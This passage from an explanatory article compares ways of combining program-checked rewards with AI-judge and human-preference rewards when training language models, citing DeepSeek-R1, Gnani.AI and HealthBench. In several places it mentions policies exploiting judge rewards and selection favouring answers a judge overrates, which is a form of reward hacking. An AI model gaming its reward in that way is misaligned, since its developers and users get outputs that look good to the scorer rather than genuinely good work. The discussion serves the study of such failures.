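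DeepSeek-R1's final training stage combined different kinds of reward successfully, at least judging by its benchmark scores, which rose sharply on general requests without falling in mathematics. Like Gnani.AI, DeepSeek assigned rewards according to the prompt, but it introduced the preference rewards only near the end of the stage.

So the policy had little time to exploit them, whereas Gnani.AI used its judge from the first step of the mixed run. Late introduction is sensible to try, but the companies also used different models, data and scorers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the timing caused the success.

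Gnani.AI's judge training used another kind of mixture, which combined the judge's ranking of each answer with program-computed terms for script, repetition and excessive reasoning. These checks still apply after the policy masters a set of problems. However, they control only the features that somebody thought to include, and the policy still lost its short extracts and many of its translations.

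For mixtures divided by prompt, Raj and colleagues suggest choosing checked problems that the policy sometimes solves, which would reduce discards by more than a factor of ten. A developer would have to repeat that selection as the policy improves.

### Checkable tasks, better judges or human preferences

Developers can respond to these results by making more of each task checkable. A program can test whether a reply is in Hindi, whether a cited paper exists or whether a form contains every required field. Raj and colleagues conclude that every output habit that matters to the product needs its own reward. Yang and colleagues agree that specific, verifiable criteria would be ideal, but they doubt that developers can write enough of them for a large dataset. Checkers also make errors, and this approach favors whatever is easy to count, while warmth or good judgment may change unnoticed.

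Improving judges could help with a much wider range of tasks. Training on known labels, separate verdicts and varying rubrics have all brought measurable gains. A judge can also be useful without being used to train a policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports that letting a judge choose the best of 40 answers raised scores by an average of 17.2 points over a single answer, as scored by a larger model that had not made the choices. A fixed policy can't adapt to the judge's weaknesses, although selection can still favor answers that the judge overrates. The main objection is that other models often supply both the labels and the final scores, so an error they share can pass through every stage.

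The case for continuing to collect human preferences is strongest where people disagree about values. Liao and colleagues note that OpenAI's rules have no ground truth, and want whoever writes such rules to state which ones take precedence instead of leaving that implicit in a judge's decisions. Gnani.AI's judge learned what counts as a helpful answer in Hindi or Tamil from another model's choices, and only people who speak those languages can check whether it learned this correctly.

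Paying people to choose between answers is expensive, and their choices can reward length and agreement for poor reasons. People can instead write the criteria for grading answers, as physicians did for HealthBench. A patient or another doctor can then dispute a particular criterion or its weight, which is hard to do with one preference among thousands of votes.
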